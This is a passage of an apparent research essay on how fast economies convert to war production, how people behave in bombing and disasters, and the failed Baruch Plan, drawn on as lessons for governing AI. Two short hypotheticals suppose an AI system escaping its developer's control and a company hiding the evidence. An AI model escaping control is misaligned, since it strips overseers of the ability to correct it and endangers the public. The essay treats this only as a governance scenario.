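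Two oceans protected American industry from attack, so no American manager had to rebuild a bombed factory. The attack on Pearl Harbor also settled who the enemy was and what victory would mean, though it did not unite the country completely. According to surveys that Gropman cites, about 17 million Americans opposed the war in some way in the spring of 1942, and workers held almost 5,000 strikes in 1944. Having a clear enemy mattered largely because it let the government tax, ration and give orders on a scale that voters would not have accepted in 1939.

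Gropman thinks the United States could have mobilised faster. He blames rivalry between agencies and a lack of central direction, and suggests that better organisation might have shortened the war. Field finds it hard to see how mobilisation in 1942 and 1943 could have been any quicker. Both could be right if the avoidable delays came mainly before Pearl Harbor, by which time the United States had completed only one in twelve of the aircraft it would build by the end of the war.

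### Soviet factories under invasion

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and within two days the Soviet leadership set up a council to move people and industry out of reach. By the official count, railway crews carried 1,523 factories to the Volga, the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia between July and December. More than ten million people also went east.

Soviet output collapsed at first, with aircraft deliveries falling from about 2,300 in September 1941 to about 600 in November, but it recovered within months. In the autumn, workers from a large tank factory in Kharkiv moved their machines to a railway-wagon works in the Urals, where they assembled their first 25 tanks before the end of December. Total Soviet tank production rose from about 6,600 in 1941 to 24,400 in 1942, and aircraft production rose from about 15,700 to 25,400.

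The Kharkiv workers seem to have done far better than those at Willow Run, but their task was different. They were making a tank they already knew, from a finished design and with many of their own machines. The Soviet government had spent the 1930s building heavy industry in the Urals, so the evacuated factories had steel, power and often buildings ready for them. It had also rearmed heavily before the invasion. The evacuation is therefore better evidence of how quickly an economy already geared to war can recover than of how quickly a civilian one can convert.

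A democracy would also struggle to copy the Soviet methods. A decree of December 1941 treated war workers who left their jobs without permission as deserters, and civilians went hungry so that soldiers and arms workers could eat. The army gained the months that the factories needed by retreating hundreds of miles, and an enormous number of people died. American supplies later helped to sustain production. According to Gropman, Stalin told Roosevelt and Churchill in December 1943 that the Allies would lose the war without American machines.

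### Did mobilisation make factories more productive?

Historians agree that the United States made an enormous quantity of weapons, but not on whether its factories became more efficient in the process or how much the population had to give up.

In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), the economic historian Alexander Field argues that US manufacturing productivity fell between 1941 and 1948. He chose those years for his main comparison because factories in both mostly made ordinary goods with market prices. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital such as buildings and machines, fell by 1.4% a year over that period, after rising by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941. By 1948, a given amount of labour and capital produced about 9% less than in 1941.

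Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates a much steeper fall in productivity, of 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945. He considers figures for the war years less certain because about 40% of manufacturing in 1944 was munitions, which had no real market price. He attributes the decline mainly to the sudden change in what factories made. Productivity also suffered from shortages of rubber and petroleum, hoarding, and production lines that stopped whenever a part ran out.

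Ilzetzki (2024), by contrast, found that aircraft plants became more productive when the government ordered more from them. Earlier research had shown that plants with more experience needed less labour per aircraft, but the government may have sent its orders to plants that were already improving. To avoid this problem, Ilzetzki used changes in military strategy. When commanders wanted more bombers, orders rose at bomber plants in general, whether or not a particular plant was doing well. He therefore predicted the demand on each plant from the output of all other plants making the same broad type of aircraft.

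Ilzetzki's data came from monthly reports in which 61 plants gave the air force the hours of labour that went into the last aircraft they finished that month. In the average plant, 1% more demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. The effect on output per hour was about 60% larger in plants that had been running their equipment hardest at the start of the war. Those plants were more likely to adopt assembly-line methods, sent more work to outside workshops and did more to limit absenteeism. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity".

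Both findings can be correct, as an example from Field shows. Suppose the only product of a war economy is heavy bombers. Workers build B-24s at falling cost. The factory then stops to install new tools and starts again with B-29s, which are expensive at first and become cheaper. Costs would be falling at almost any moment, yet productivity could be lower at the end than at the beginning. Ilzetzki measured learning within each model at each plant, while Field's figures also include the losses from switching between products. The B-29 cost about three times as much as the B-24, and there was no market to show whether it was three times as useful.

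For an emergency, the losses from switching to new products matter more than the gains from learning. These losses mean that the United States produced its weapons mostly by adding labour, machines and money, and that it had to add more each time the armed services wanted something new.

In *Wartime Prosperity?* (1992), the economist Robert Higgs questions the other common belief about the period, that the war brought prosperity. Standard statistics show that output soared, unemployment almost disappeared and even consumer spending rose. Higgs argues that these statistics mislead in a command economy. Official prices understated inflation when the government fixed them and shops had little to sell, unemployment fell largely because the armed forces took in millions of people, and much of the measured output consisted of weapons. He concludes that consumers became worse off during the war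 and that real prosperity returned only afterwards. This suggests that Americans gave up more for the aircraft they built than the national accounts show, though an argument about living standards does not cast doubt on the count of aircraft.

The economist Robert Gordon remains sceptical of Field's argument, but Rockoff finds it persuasive in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*. Rockoff also suggested that mobilisation left Americans more confident that they could solve big problems. Field replied that the same confidence may have helped lead their government into the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, and then into the Vietnam War.

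## Can industrial countries still convert that fast?

The best modern test of wartime production began in February 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukrainian forces fired 180,000 to 240,000 shells a month that year, according to the European Court of Auditors' review *EU defence policy in the spotlight* (2026). EU countries made 300,000 to 400,000 shells in the whole of 2022, enough for about two months of Ukrainian fire at that rate, at best. The United States made about 14,000 a month.

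Western governments were not at war themselves, and none ordered its car makers to stop making cars. But they announced how many shells they would produce and by when, so their results can be checked against their promises.

### Artillery shells since 2022

The US Army planned to make 100,000 artillery shells a month by October 2025, but in March 2026 it was making 36,000, according to the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026). One factory forges a shell's steel body and another fills it with explosive. Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026) reports that the supply of bodies limited production. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the output of bodies at each plant.

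| Plant | Planned per month | Actual, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |

The two Pennsylvania plants together account for exactly 36,000, so the army's total may leave out the Canadian one.

The Mesquite artillery shell plant cost the army $469 million. Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, quotes the inspector general's explanation. The contractor, a division of General Dynamics, proposed buying machines designed for an older shell and adapting them to a newer one that is slightly longer and heavier. Army officials knew this was risky, but the machines were available and they expected adapting them to be faster than ordering new ones. They issued the contract in November 2022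 and opened the plant in May 2024. Almost two years later, it had not made a single shell body that met the specification. The army now plans to get 20,000 bodies a month from Mesquite and another 9,000 from suppliers that should be ready by December 2028.

In March 2023, EU governments promised Ukraine a million shells and missiles within 12 months. They delivered the millionth in November 2024, eight months late. These deliveries could come from existing stocks as well as new production. The EU also aimed to have the capacity to produce two million shells a year by the end of 2025, according to EUbusiness. Thierry Breton, then an EU commissioner, had been more ambitious. Nordot quotes him as expecting 1.7 million a year by the end of 2024 and 2.5 million in 2025.

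In February 2026 the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said that Europe was making more than two million shells a year, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026). If so, the EU met its official target roughly on time, though it missed Breton's. The evidence is weaker than for the United States, where the figure comes from an investigation rather than an interview with a politician.

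If both figures are accurate, EU output grew by about 70% a year from 2022. The American target implied almost the same rate, but actual American output grew by about 26% a year, so it took roughly three years to double.

Russia probably makes more shells than the EU, but nobody outside Russia knows how many. Defence Industry Europe's *NATO now producing more ammunition than Russia, says Secretary General Mark Rutte* cites estimates for 2024 ranging from 2 million to 4.5 million. NATO (2026) projected in July that its members could make about four million shells a year by 2027, almost twice as many as in 2025.

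### Drones from workshops

Ukraine's own industry grew very differently. Its most common new weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers through a live camera feed, usually into a target. Production began in small workshops rather than traditional factories and rose to more than two million drones a year.

An FPV drone is quick to assemble because other industries already make its motors, cameras and circuit boards in huge numbers. A new workshop needs a room, some tools and people who can solder, and hundreds of workshops can start at once. Makers can also change the design from one batch to the next, which the bomber factories of the 1940s could not do cheaply. *Keynote speech by Commissioner Kubilius at NATO-Ukraine Defence Innovators Forum* credits Ukraine with an industry that can scale up "good enough" production, and contrasts this with Europe.

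Ukraine can also make more complex weapons quickly. It began producing a cruise missile called the Flamingo in 2025, and Kubilius expected it to make 700 in 2026, according to Абрамович in *Кубілюс*, a Ukrainian-language news report. He said that EU countries had made 250 cruise missiles in 2025. The Ukrainian figure was a forecast, however, and a count of missiles does not show how well they work.

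Other countries are trying to copy the drone model. Judson (2025) reports in *Army's big drone ambition runs into the hard part* that the US Army is turning depots and arsenals that once made tank parts and shells into a network of drone factories. This is industrial conversion in the strict sense, though the army is converting its own plants rather than those of civilian firms.

### Growth before and after a shock

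*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, compares these recent cases with the Second World War. As a guide to how fast robot output might grow if demand soared, it looks at cases in which a sudden outside shock forced manufacturers of complex physical goods to increase production quickly. For each case, it estimates the factor by which annual production grew each year before and after the shock. The last two columns below follow from those figures.

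| Case | Before | After | After ÷ before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
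| US and EU shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that, in the most comparable cases, a demand shock multiplies the annual growth factor (one year's output divided by the previous year's) by 1.4 to 2.2. For example, if production of a machine is growing by 25% a year, its growth factor is 1.25 and output doubles in about three years. A shock at the low end of the range would raise the factor to 1.75, and output would double in 15 months. At the high end, the factor would be 2.75 and output would double in 8 months.

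The range comes from only four of the six cases, with rubber far above it and drones below it. Ukraine's drone industry must have multiplied by much more than the 1.32 given for drones, since it grew from workshops to two million drones a year. The figure is probably lower because it covers world production, which was already large.

The ratio also depends on the date chosen for the start of the shock. American output of military aircraft already grew 2.7-fold in 1940, before the United States entered the war, so a table that counted 1940 as a normal year would show a much smaller acceleration. Denain and Rivière looked for rapid increases, so their table is a better guide to what factories can achieve after a shock than to how often they achieve it. Combining American and European shell figures also hides the American shortfall.

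Measured from the shock that prompted each build-up, shell production since 2022 has grown more slowly than American fighter or tank production did in the Second World War, and somewhat more slowly than Soviet tank production.

### Building and refitting factories

Some of that gap comes from the time it takes to build a factory. Denain and Rivière estimate that China can build one in 6 to 9 months if cost is not a constraint, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries, equivalent projects take two years or more.

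Refitting an existing plant is faster. Denain and Rivière estimate that fully refitting an American car assembly plant takes 6 to 10 months, and cite a Ford plant in Louisville that switched from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. But that plant was still making cars after the switch, and a refit for a product the workers have never made would probably take longer, as Ford found when it first made aircraft engines at its main car plant.

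These times also run only to the start of production. The army had its building at Mesquite 18 months after issuing the contract, which is quick by Western standards, but 22 months later the plant had still produced nothing usable. Ford took less than those 40 months to build the Willow Run bomber plant and reach a rate of one bomber an hour. Willow Run is the most famous American success of its kind and Mesquite may be the worst failure of the shell programme, so the comparison exaggerates the general decline. It does show that counting new buildings is a poor way to predict output.

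### What differs from 1942

Modern weapons are more complex than those of the 1940s, and this greatly slows production of some of them. A US contractor has delivered only 1.5% of the advanced tank shells it was due to supply between 2021 and 2026, according to Peck (2026), *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell*. But complexity cannot explain much of the shortage of ordinary artillery shells, which are still forged steel filled with explosive.

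Thin supply chains are a better explanation for those. *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (Peck, 2026) reports that the US government has a single plant for howitzer barrels, which cannot keep up with demand. In Europe, shortages of gunpowder and explosives held up production. The European Commission's *ASAP* (2025) describes a grant of €66.7 million to one Norwegian firm to more than double its output of explosives. When a whole industry depends on one or two suppliers, adding workers or money anywhere else achieves little.

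Europe also had little idle capacity, unlike the United States in 1940. The European Court of Auditors describes an arms industry that had spent decades producing at low rates and had limited room for a surge. Between the invasion and June 2023, EU countries bought 78% of their new arms from outside the EU, and 63% from the United States alone. Britain and France also turned to American factories in 1939 and 1940, but those factories had room to grow.

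Finally, governments were working under peacetime law. The EU budget cannot pay for military operations, though it can support the arms industry. The Council of the European Union has published a defence roadmap that calls for changing procedures "inherited from peace time". The United States did relax some of its rules. In August 2025 the army awarded a $635 million contract for a new shell plant in Iowa without competition and before settling all the terms (Chambers, 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*). But the army had also skipped competition for Mesquite, and this worried officials at the Scranton plant, who told investigators of their concern and had found the same contractor slow and poor at maintaining equipment.

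Poor coordination, on the other hand, is not new. The US defence department has no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to what the forces need, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*). The finding came almost five years after the invasion of Ukraine, which is longer than the United States took to settle its agencies' quarrels in the Second World War.

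### Lost ability or weaker commitment?

The slower modern figures could mean that Western countries have forgotten how to expand production, or that they have not tried very hard. The difference matters for AI because a warning shot could strengthen a government's commitment within weeks, but could not supply toolmakers or trained inspectors the country lacked.

Plenty of evidence points to weak commitment by governments. In December 2024, almost three years into the war, Kubilius said that European governments were still not ordering enough and that manufacturers would not expand without long-term contracts, according to the Kyiv Independent's *EU to produce 2 million artillery shells in 2025*. The EU's main ammunition law took effect in July 2023, 17 months after the invasion, according to the European Parliament's *Act in Support of Ammunition Production*. The law's €500 million came from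 two other defence funds. The US Army signed the contract for the Iowa plant three and a half years after the invasion. Measuring from February 2022 therefore counts these delays in government decisions as slowness in industry.

The effort was also much smaller. NATO members agreed in 2025 to invest 5% of national output in defence, whereas the United States spent 47% of its national income on the war in 1943. British rearmament in the 1930s is a fairer comparison. It also ran late, but aircraft output surged once the country was fighting for survival.

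Weak commitment cannot explain every shortfall, though. General Dynamics ran the plants at Scranton, Wilkes-Barre and Mesquite for the same customer during the same emergency. One met its target, one struggled to upgrade its equipment and one made nothing. The army had issued the Mesquite contract within nine months of the invasion and paid for the plant, so the problem there was getting a new process to work.

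Russia is a poor test of how fast a committed country can convert its civilian economy, because it had already built up its arms industry before the invasion. It puts almost half of its national budget into the war, by NATO's account, and made 2,000 cruise and ballistic missiles in 2025, eight times the EU's total. Its military spending is only about 85% of the EU's, according to Eunews, so the amount of money cannot be the whole explanation for the difference in output.

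Weaker commitment probably explains most of the gap in speed between industrial conversion today and in 1942, since no Western government has attempted anything on that scale. The American shell shortfall is the best evidence so far that some ability has been lost as well. Timing each plant from its first fully funded, long-term order, instead of from the invasion, would give better evidence. If plants with such orders usually deliver on time, governments could go faster by committing earlier. If they keep missing their dates, as Mesquite did, countries would first have to rebuild the missing skills and suppliers. The next few years should provide many more cases, because NATO countries invested $37 billion in expanding their arms industries in the past year.

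## Do people panic or cooperate when disaster comes?

Arms factories need workers to keep turning up, and before the Second World War British officials doubted that they would. They expected bombing to kill huge numbers of civilians and panic the survivors. In 1931 one committee suggested a police cordon around London to stop people fleeing. By 1938 the police wanted 17,000 soldiers and 20,000 extra constables to control the crowds.

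### How the forecast was made

*The Expected Consequences* (1950), by Richard Titmuss, who wrote the official history of Britain's wartime social services, traces the casualty estimates in these forecasts to 16 night raids on London in 1917 and 1918. About 21 tons of bombs had killed or injured 1,088 people, or roughly 50 per ton. Planners simply multiplied 50 by the tonnage they thought Germany could drop. But the 1,088 included 130 people hit by shells from Britain's own anti-aircraft guns and 28 hurt in a rush to a shelter.

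After raids on Barcelona in March 1938, during the Spanish Civil War, British officials raised their estimate to 72 casualties per ton of bombs. In mid-1939 the Home Office received data on almost all the bombing of Barcelona, which showed 17 casualties per ton. This was close to what Britain later experienced, but Titmuss could not tell how seriously anyone took the lower figure.

The fear of panic rested on even less evidence. Titmuss went through thousands of official papers and found little behind it except instinct and reports from the First World War, when as many as 300,000 Londoners had sheltered in Underground stations in a single night. Officials took this as a sign of weak morale, though sheltering underground is a sensible response to bombing. In 1938 a group of psychiatrists went further, telling the Ministry of Health that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three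 to one.

Titmuss gives the results in two later chapters, *Arithmetic of Stress* and *Argument of Strain*.

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in 60 days | about 60,000 in the whole war |
| Civilians injured | 1.2 million in 60 days | about 235,000 in the whole war, 86,000 of them seriously |
| Casualties per ton of bombs | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities |
| Psychiatric cases | 3 to 4 million in six months | no rise at hospitals and clinics |

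In a sample of more than 28,000 patients at psychiatric clinics between 1940 and 1942, doctors linked only about 3% of cases to air raids. The suicide rate among women fell by a fifth, and convictions for drunkenness halved. Workers who permanently lost their homes missed about six days of work on average. In the spring of 1941 thousands of people walked out of bombed cities each evening to sleep in the countryside, which worried the government. But they missed no more work than people who slept at home, unless their houses were badly damaged.

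If anything, Londoners became too calm. In several South London boroughs in December 1940, only about half of the people with a shelter nearby used it. The Ministry of Home Security estimated that full use would have halved the deaths and serious injuries from 250 kg bombs.

The planners had also prepared for mass deaths, sending local authorities a million burial forms, but the number of homeless people surprised them. By June 1941, bombing had driven about 2.25 million people from their homes, many of them only temporarily.

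### Was the distress hidden?

Some historians reject this reassuring account, as Jones (2016) describes in *Air raids and the crowd*. Angus Calder found evidence of fear "bordering on panic" in 1940, and Clive Ponting attributed much of the "Blitz spirit" to propaganda and censorship. The government had already censored reports of air raids in the First World War, partly to keep the public calm, according to *When war came home*. But censorship is a weaker objection to records that officials kept for their own use. *Public Panic and Morale* drew on restricted government investigations and intelligence reports and still found that panic had been rare.

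Distress may have taken other forms. In 1941 Tom Harrisson, a founder of the social research organisation Mass-Observation, argued that traumatised people went to bed and stayed there, too ashamed to see a doctor. A psychiatrist at Guy's Hospital in London reported more patients with physical symptoms that he could not explain. Jones, Woolven and Wessely (2004), in *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, found little evidence that admissions for mental illness rose appreciably, but left open whether stomach complaints and similar disorders did. Titmuss himself cites research linking bombing to perforated ulcers, which doctors could diagnose whether or not a patient admitted fear. Many people probably suffered more than the clinic figures suggest, but continued to work.

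Britain's planners had also feared a much heavier attack, with more bombs falling on London in the first fortnight than actually fell in the whole war. By Jones's figures, the bombing killed about 0.3% of the city's population. But German and Japanese cities were bombed far more heavily, and *Panic* (Clarke, 2002) reports that American investigators found little chaos there either, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm.

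Titmuss thought the British were resilient partly because they had useful work, saw the better-off facing the same risks and, in most cases, could leave if they wanted to. Greater London lost 17% of its population around the outbreak of war, before any bombs fell, and only 12% during the year of heavy bombing. Historians cited by Leeds Beckett University argue that morale also held up better in spread-out cities such as London than in those where bombs fell on a single centre, because more of the city could keep functioning.

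### What disaster researchers mean by panic

After the war, sociologists began to study how people behave in floods, fires and earthquakes. In *The Sociology of Panic*, Quarantelli (2001) distinguishes two common meanings of "panic". One is extreme and groundless fear. The other is flight in which people abandon even their strongest social ties, as when parents leave young children behind to save themselves. People flee in this way only when they have some hope of escape, so miners who know they are trapped do not panic in this sense.

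The sociologist Norris Johnson studied two disasters that looked like panic, and Clarke retells both. In 1977 a fire at a Kentucky nightclub killed 165 people. Most of the roughly 1,200 people in the main room queued calmly at two side exits. Some screamed, pushed or climbed over tables, but only once smoke and flames came in. More would have lived if they had felt some urgency sooner. In 1979, 11 people died in a crush outside a concert in Cincinnati. People near those who had fallen tried to form a protective ring around them, but the crowd behind did not know what had happened and kept pressing forward.

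Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, told Clarke that he could recall only "a very few marginal instances" of panic in nearly 700 field studies. He was relying on memory rather than a count, and Clarke acknowledges that nobody has surveyed disasters as a whole. Clarke's later paper, *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events* (2003), calls panic rare "at least in the United States". The definitions of panic also require irrational or selfish behaviour, so they exclude many frightened reactions, such as running from a collapsing skyscraper. But one can accept that people in danger often help strangers without settling what counts as panic.

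### Why officials expect panic and hold back warnings

Survivors often say that everyone panicked when they mean that everyone was afraid, and journalists repeat the word. Quarantelli describes a Swedish radio station that broadcast a fictional news report about a nuclear accident. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic. Researchers who surveyed the audience found that fewer than 10% had believed the broadcast, fewer than 1% had acted on it and nobody had fled.

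Blaming panic can also suit those in charge. In 2001 about 130 people died in what newspapers called a stampede at a football stadium in Ghana. The police had fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000, and the exits were locked.

Officials who expect the public to panic have a reason to keep quiet. Before the war, the British government did not publish its conclusions about how much damage bombing would do to property, perhaps to avoid alarming people. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators failed to tell even government officials how serious it was, because they were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern". *Fear of Fear* (2003), an essay on communicating risk, calls this reaction "panic panic". A note added to the essay in 2005 alleges that officials who knew a tsunami might be heading for Southeast Asia in 2004 gave no warning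 because they feared panic. Motives are hard to establish, and officials may also keep quiet because they are unsure or want to protect businesses. *Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) argues that people in power sometimes also cause panic or panic themselves.

Officials are sometimes right to worry about panic. In the run-up to 2000, many people expected old software to fail, and the chair of the US Federal Reserve feared that bank customers would rush to withdraw their money. A bank run can happen even when everyone acts rationally, since it makes sense to withdraw your money if everyone else is about to. Quarantelli excludes financial panics, so his findings offer little reassurance about them.

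An AI company that found one of its models trying to escape control might keep quiet for similar reasons. Society would then take longer to recognise the danger, because the people who could act would not have the evidence. The research on panic does little to justify such secrecy, except perhaps where a warning could cause a bank run.

### War and cooperation

Disaster studies mostly cover hours or days, but economists and political scientists have asked whether people who lived through wartime violence behave differently years later. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 16 papers and concluded that these people cooperate more. In Sierra Leone, for instance, people whose households had directly suffered violence in the civil war were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings than those whose households had not.

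Some of the studies used games with real rewards. In a dictator game, a player divides money with an anonymous person who has no say, so any gift suggests generosity or a sense of fairness. Across such games, people exposed to violence were more generous or cooperative towards members of their own group by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a standard deviation measures how much people normally differ). Towards outsiders the increase was only 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero, and that estimate was based on just four results.

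A much larger review has since weakened the hopeful part of this finding. Barceló (2025), in *Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence*, reanalysed data from 172 studies in more than 50 countries. People exposed to violence joined more social groups, though he warns that selective publication may exaggerate the effect. He found no reliable increase in voting, altruism or general trust. He found more hostility towards wartime enemies and stronger attachment to people's own side, but little sign that attitudes hardened towards groups uninvolved in the conflict.

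*The impact of exposure to armed conflict on altruistic and parochial preferences*, by Kibris, Pickard and Uler, found that people exposed to conflict gave less to outsiders than unexposed people did, and no more to their own group. The study used a natural experiment, in which circumstances outside people's control determined who was exposed.

These studies compare people who saw more violence with people who saw less, usually years afterwards, so we can learn little from them about how a whole country would behave in an emergency. They do suggest that people's response would depend on whom they blamed. If Americans blamed China for an AI disaster, they might feel closer to one another and become less willing to sign a treaty with the Chinese government.

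### Support for leaders

In a crisis, people often rally to their leaders as well as to one another. Political scientists call this surge of support for leaders the rally-round-the-flag effect. John Mueller studied it in American polls in 1970, looking for international events that were sudden and dramatic and that directly involved the president. In Gallup's polls, approval of President George W. Bush rose from 51% just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to 90% about two weeks later. By the autumn of 2003 it was back to about 50%, despite a second, smaller rise when the United States invaded Iraq. Approval can rise even after a leader fails. President John F. Kennedy's rose to 83% after the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961.

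One explanation for the leader's support is patriotism. Another is that opposition politicians stop criticising the government for a while, so the public hears little except support. Either way, the leader has some months to pass laws that would normally meet resistance, which can shorten the decision delay. But the public is backing the leader rather than any particular policy, so a president could use that support to restrict AI or to pay for a race to build it.

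### When people disagree about the cause

Londoners knew who was bombing them, and people in a burning nightclub can see the fire, but harm caused by AI might be much harder to trace. Suppose hospitals and payment systems fail in several countries for a week. Some researchers blame an AI system that has escaped control, its developer blames criminal hackers, and a foreign government accuses the developer of sabotage.

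People would probably still share food and look after their neighbours, because they can do that without knowing who is at fault. But they would have to agree on what caused the disaster before they could agree to shut down datacenters, and opposition politicians would have good reason to dispute the government's account. Support for leaders might then rise only slightly or not at all, even if many people already worried about AI.

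Sociologists contrast the "altruistic community" that often forms after a natural disaster with the "corrosive community" that can follow an industrial one, when residents argue about who was responsible and who deserves compensation. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the lawsuits lasted almost two decades. Invisible dangers can also spread fear beyond the people they harm. Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, agrees that people rarely flee disasters in panic, but describes the European scare over mad cow disease as a different kind of panic, a widespread anxiety that left people distrusting scientists and government agencies. British civilians never faced gas in the war, but Jones thinks that bombs filled with mustard gas or anthrax would have eroded their morale.

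AI could also make it harder to tell whether an emergency was real. Londoners could see which houses on their street were still standing, but with convincing fake voices and video, somebody could forge an evacuation order or an official's assurance that all was well, and a company could dismiss genuine footage as fake. The Swedish broadcast suggests that a single false alarm would not send many people running. Repeated false alarms would do more damage by teaching people to ignore warnings. When war broke out, about 75% of British people carried their gas masks, but after months without an attack only 5% did. By April 1941 people in two heavily bombed London boroughs took very little notice of a siren unless they could also hear aircraft or guns. They could check a siren by listening, but people who could not trust a recording or a phone call would need some other way to check a warning,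 and checking would leave them less time to act on it.

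## How have societies answered dangers that had no enemy?

British civilians in the Blitz knew who was attacking them, but societies have also faced dangers that no country could end by winning a war. The danger from atomic weapons came from competition between governments, which failed to control the weapons when they were new. Governments largely solved ozone loss, caused partly by refrigerators, and the year 2000 fault in old computer programs. They have made slow progress on climate change, caused partly by power stations.

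| Danger | First good evidence | Commitment | Cost | Outcome | Who stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons | 1944 | None: talks failed in December 1946 | Little money, but the US would have lost its monopoly | Arms race | The US and Soviet governments and armed forces |
| Ozone loss | 1974 | 1987 | About $235 billion worldwide by 2060 (1997 estimate) | Ozone layer recovering | A few chemical companies |
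| Year 2000 fault | 1971 | About 1996 to 1998 | $300–600 billion worldwide (forecast) | Few failures | Hardly anyone |
| Climate change | 1979 | 1992, but without binding cuts | About $2 trillion a year on clean energy by 2024 | Emissions still near their peak | Fossil fuel companies, their workers and exporting countries |

As with German rearmament, the starting dates are debatable. The climate row begins with a report to the US National Academy of Sciences that estimated doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. But scientists had understood the basic mechanism since the nineteenth century.

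### The Baruch Plan

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, a year before the first atomic bomb exploded, and warned them of a future arms race. He wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on controlling it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but he had mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. That September, two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years.

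After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 showed what the atomic bomb could do, ideas that would have sounded absurd a year earlier became official policy. In March 1946 a group of consultants that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, completed the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They thought inspectors alone could never keep the peace, because a country could use the same uranium for a power station or a bomb. They proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every atomic plant with a military use. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would gain a great advantage if the agreement collapsed.

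President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He had toughened the plan so that violators would face swift punishment and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The Soviet Union would also have to reveal its uranium deposits at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

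Five days later the Soviet delegate proposed the reverse order, in which all atomic bombs would be destroyed within three months and the veto would stay. In December the commission voted ten to none for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, the commission was dissolved in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957.

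Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, saw a problem with the order of the steps in the American plan for international control of atomic energy. He compared the Soviet Union to a player with only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. The plan required it to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Reversing the order would have created the same problem for the Americans. Inspections raised a similar difficulty, because any thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed bombing targets to its air force.

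Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and many American officials wanted to keep theirs because the United States had too few soldiers to defend Europe without it. Many of those officials were also sure that the Soviet Union was years away from having a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought that it lacked both good uranium and precision industry. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them.

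Fear of the atomic bomb led some people to favour war over disarmament. Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had its own bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, previously known for his pacifism, urged the United States to threaten war.

Recognising the danger was therefore not the main obstacle. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, formally offered to give them up under the Baruch Plan, which shows how far a shock can widen the range of policies that governments will consider. But each side's safety seemed to depend on the other going first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, contrasts the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By then the United States and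 the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and both gained from preventing other countries from getting the bomb. They could also keep their own weapons, which made the treaty much easier for them to accept.

### The ozone layer

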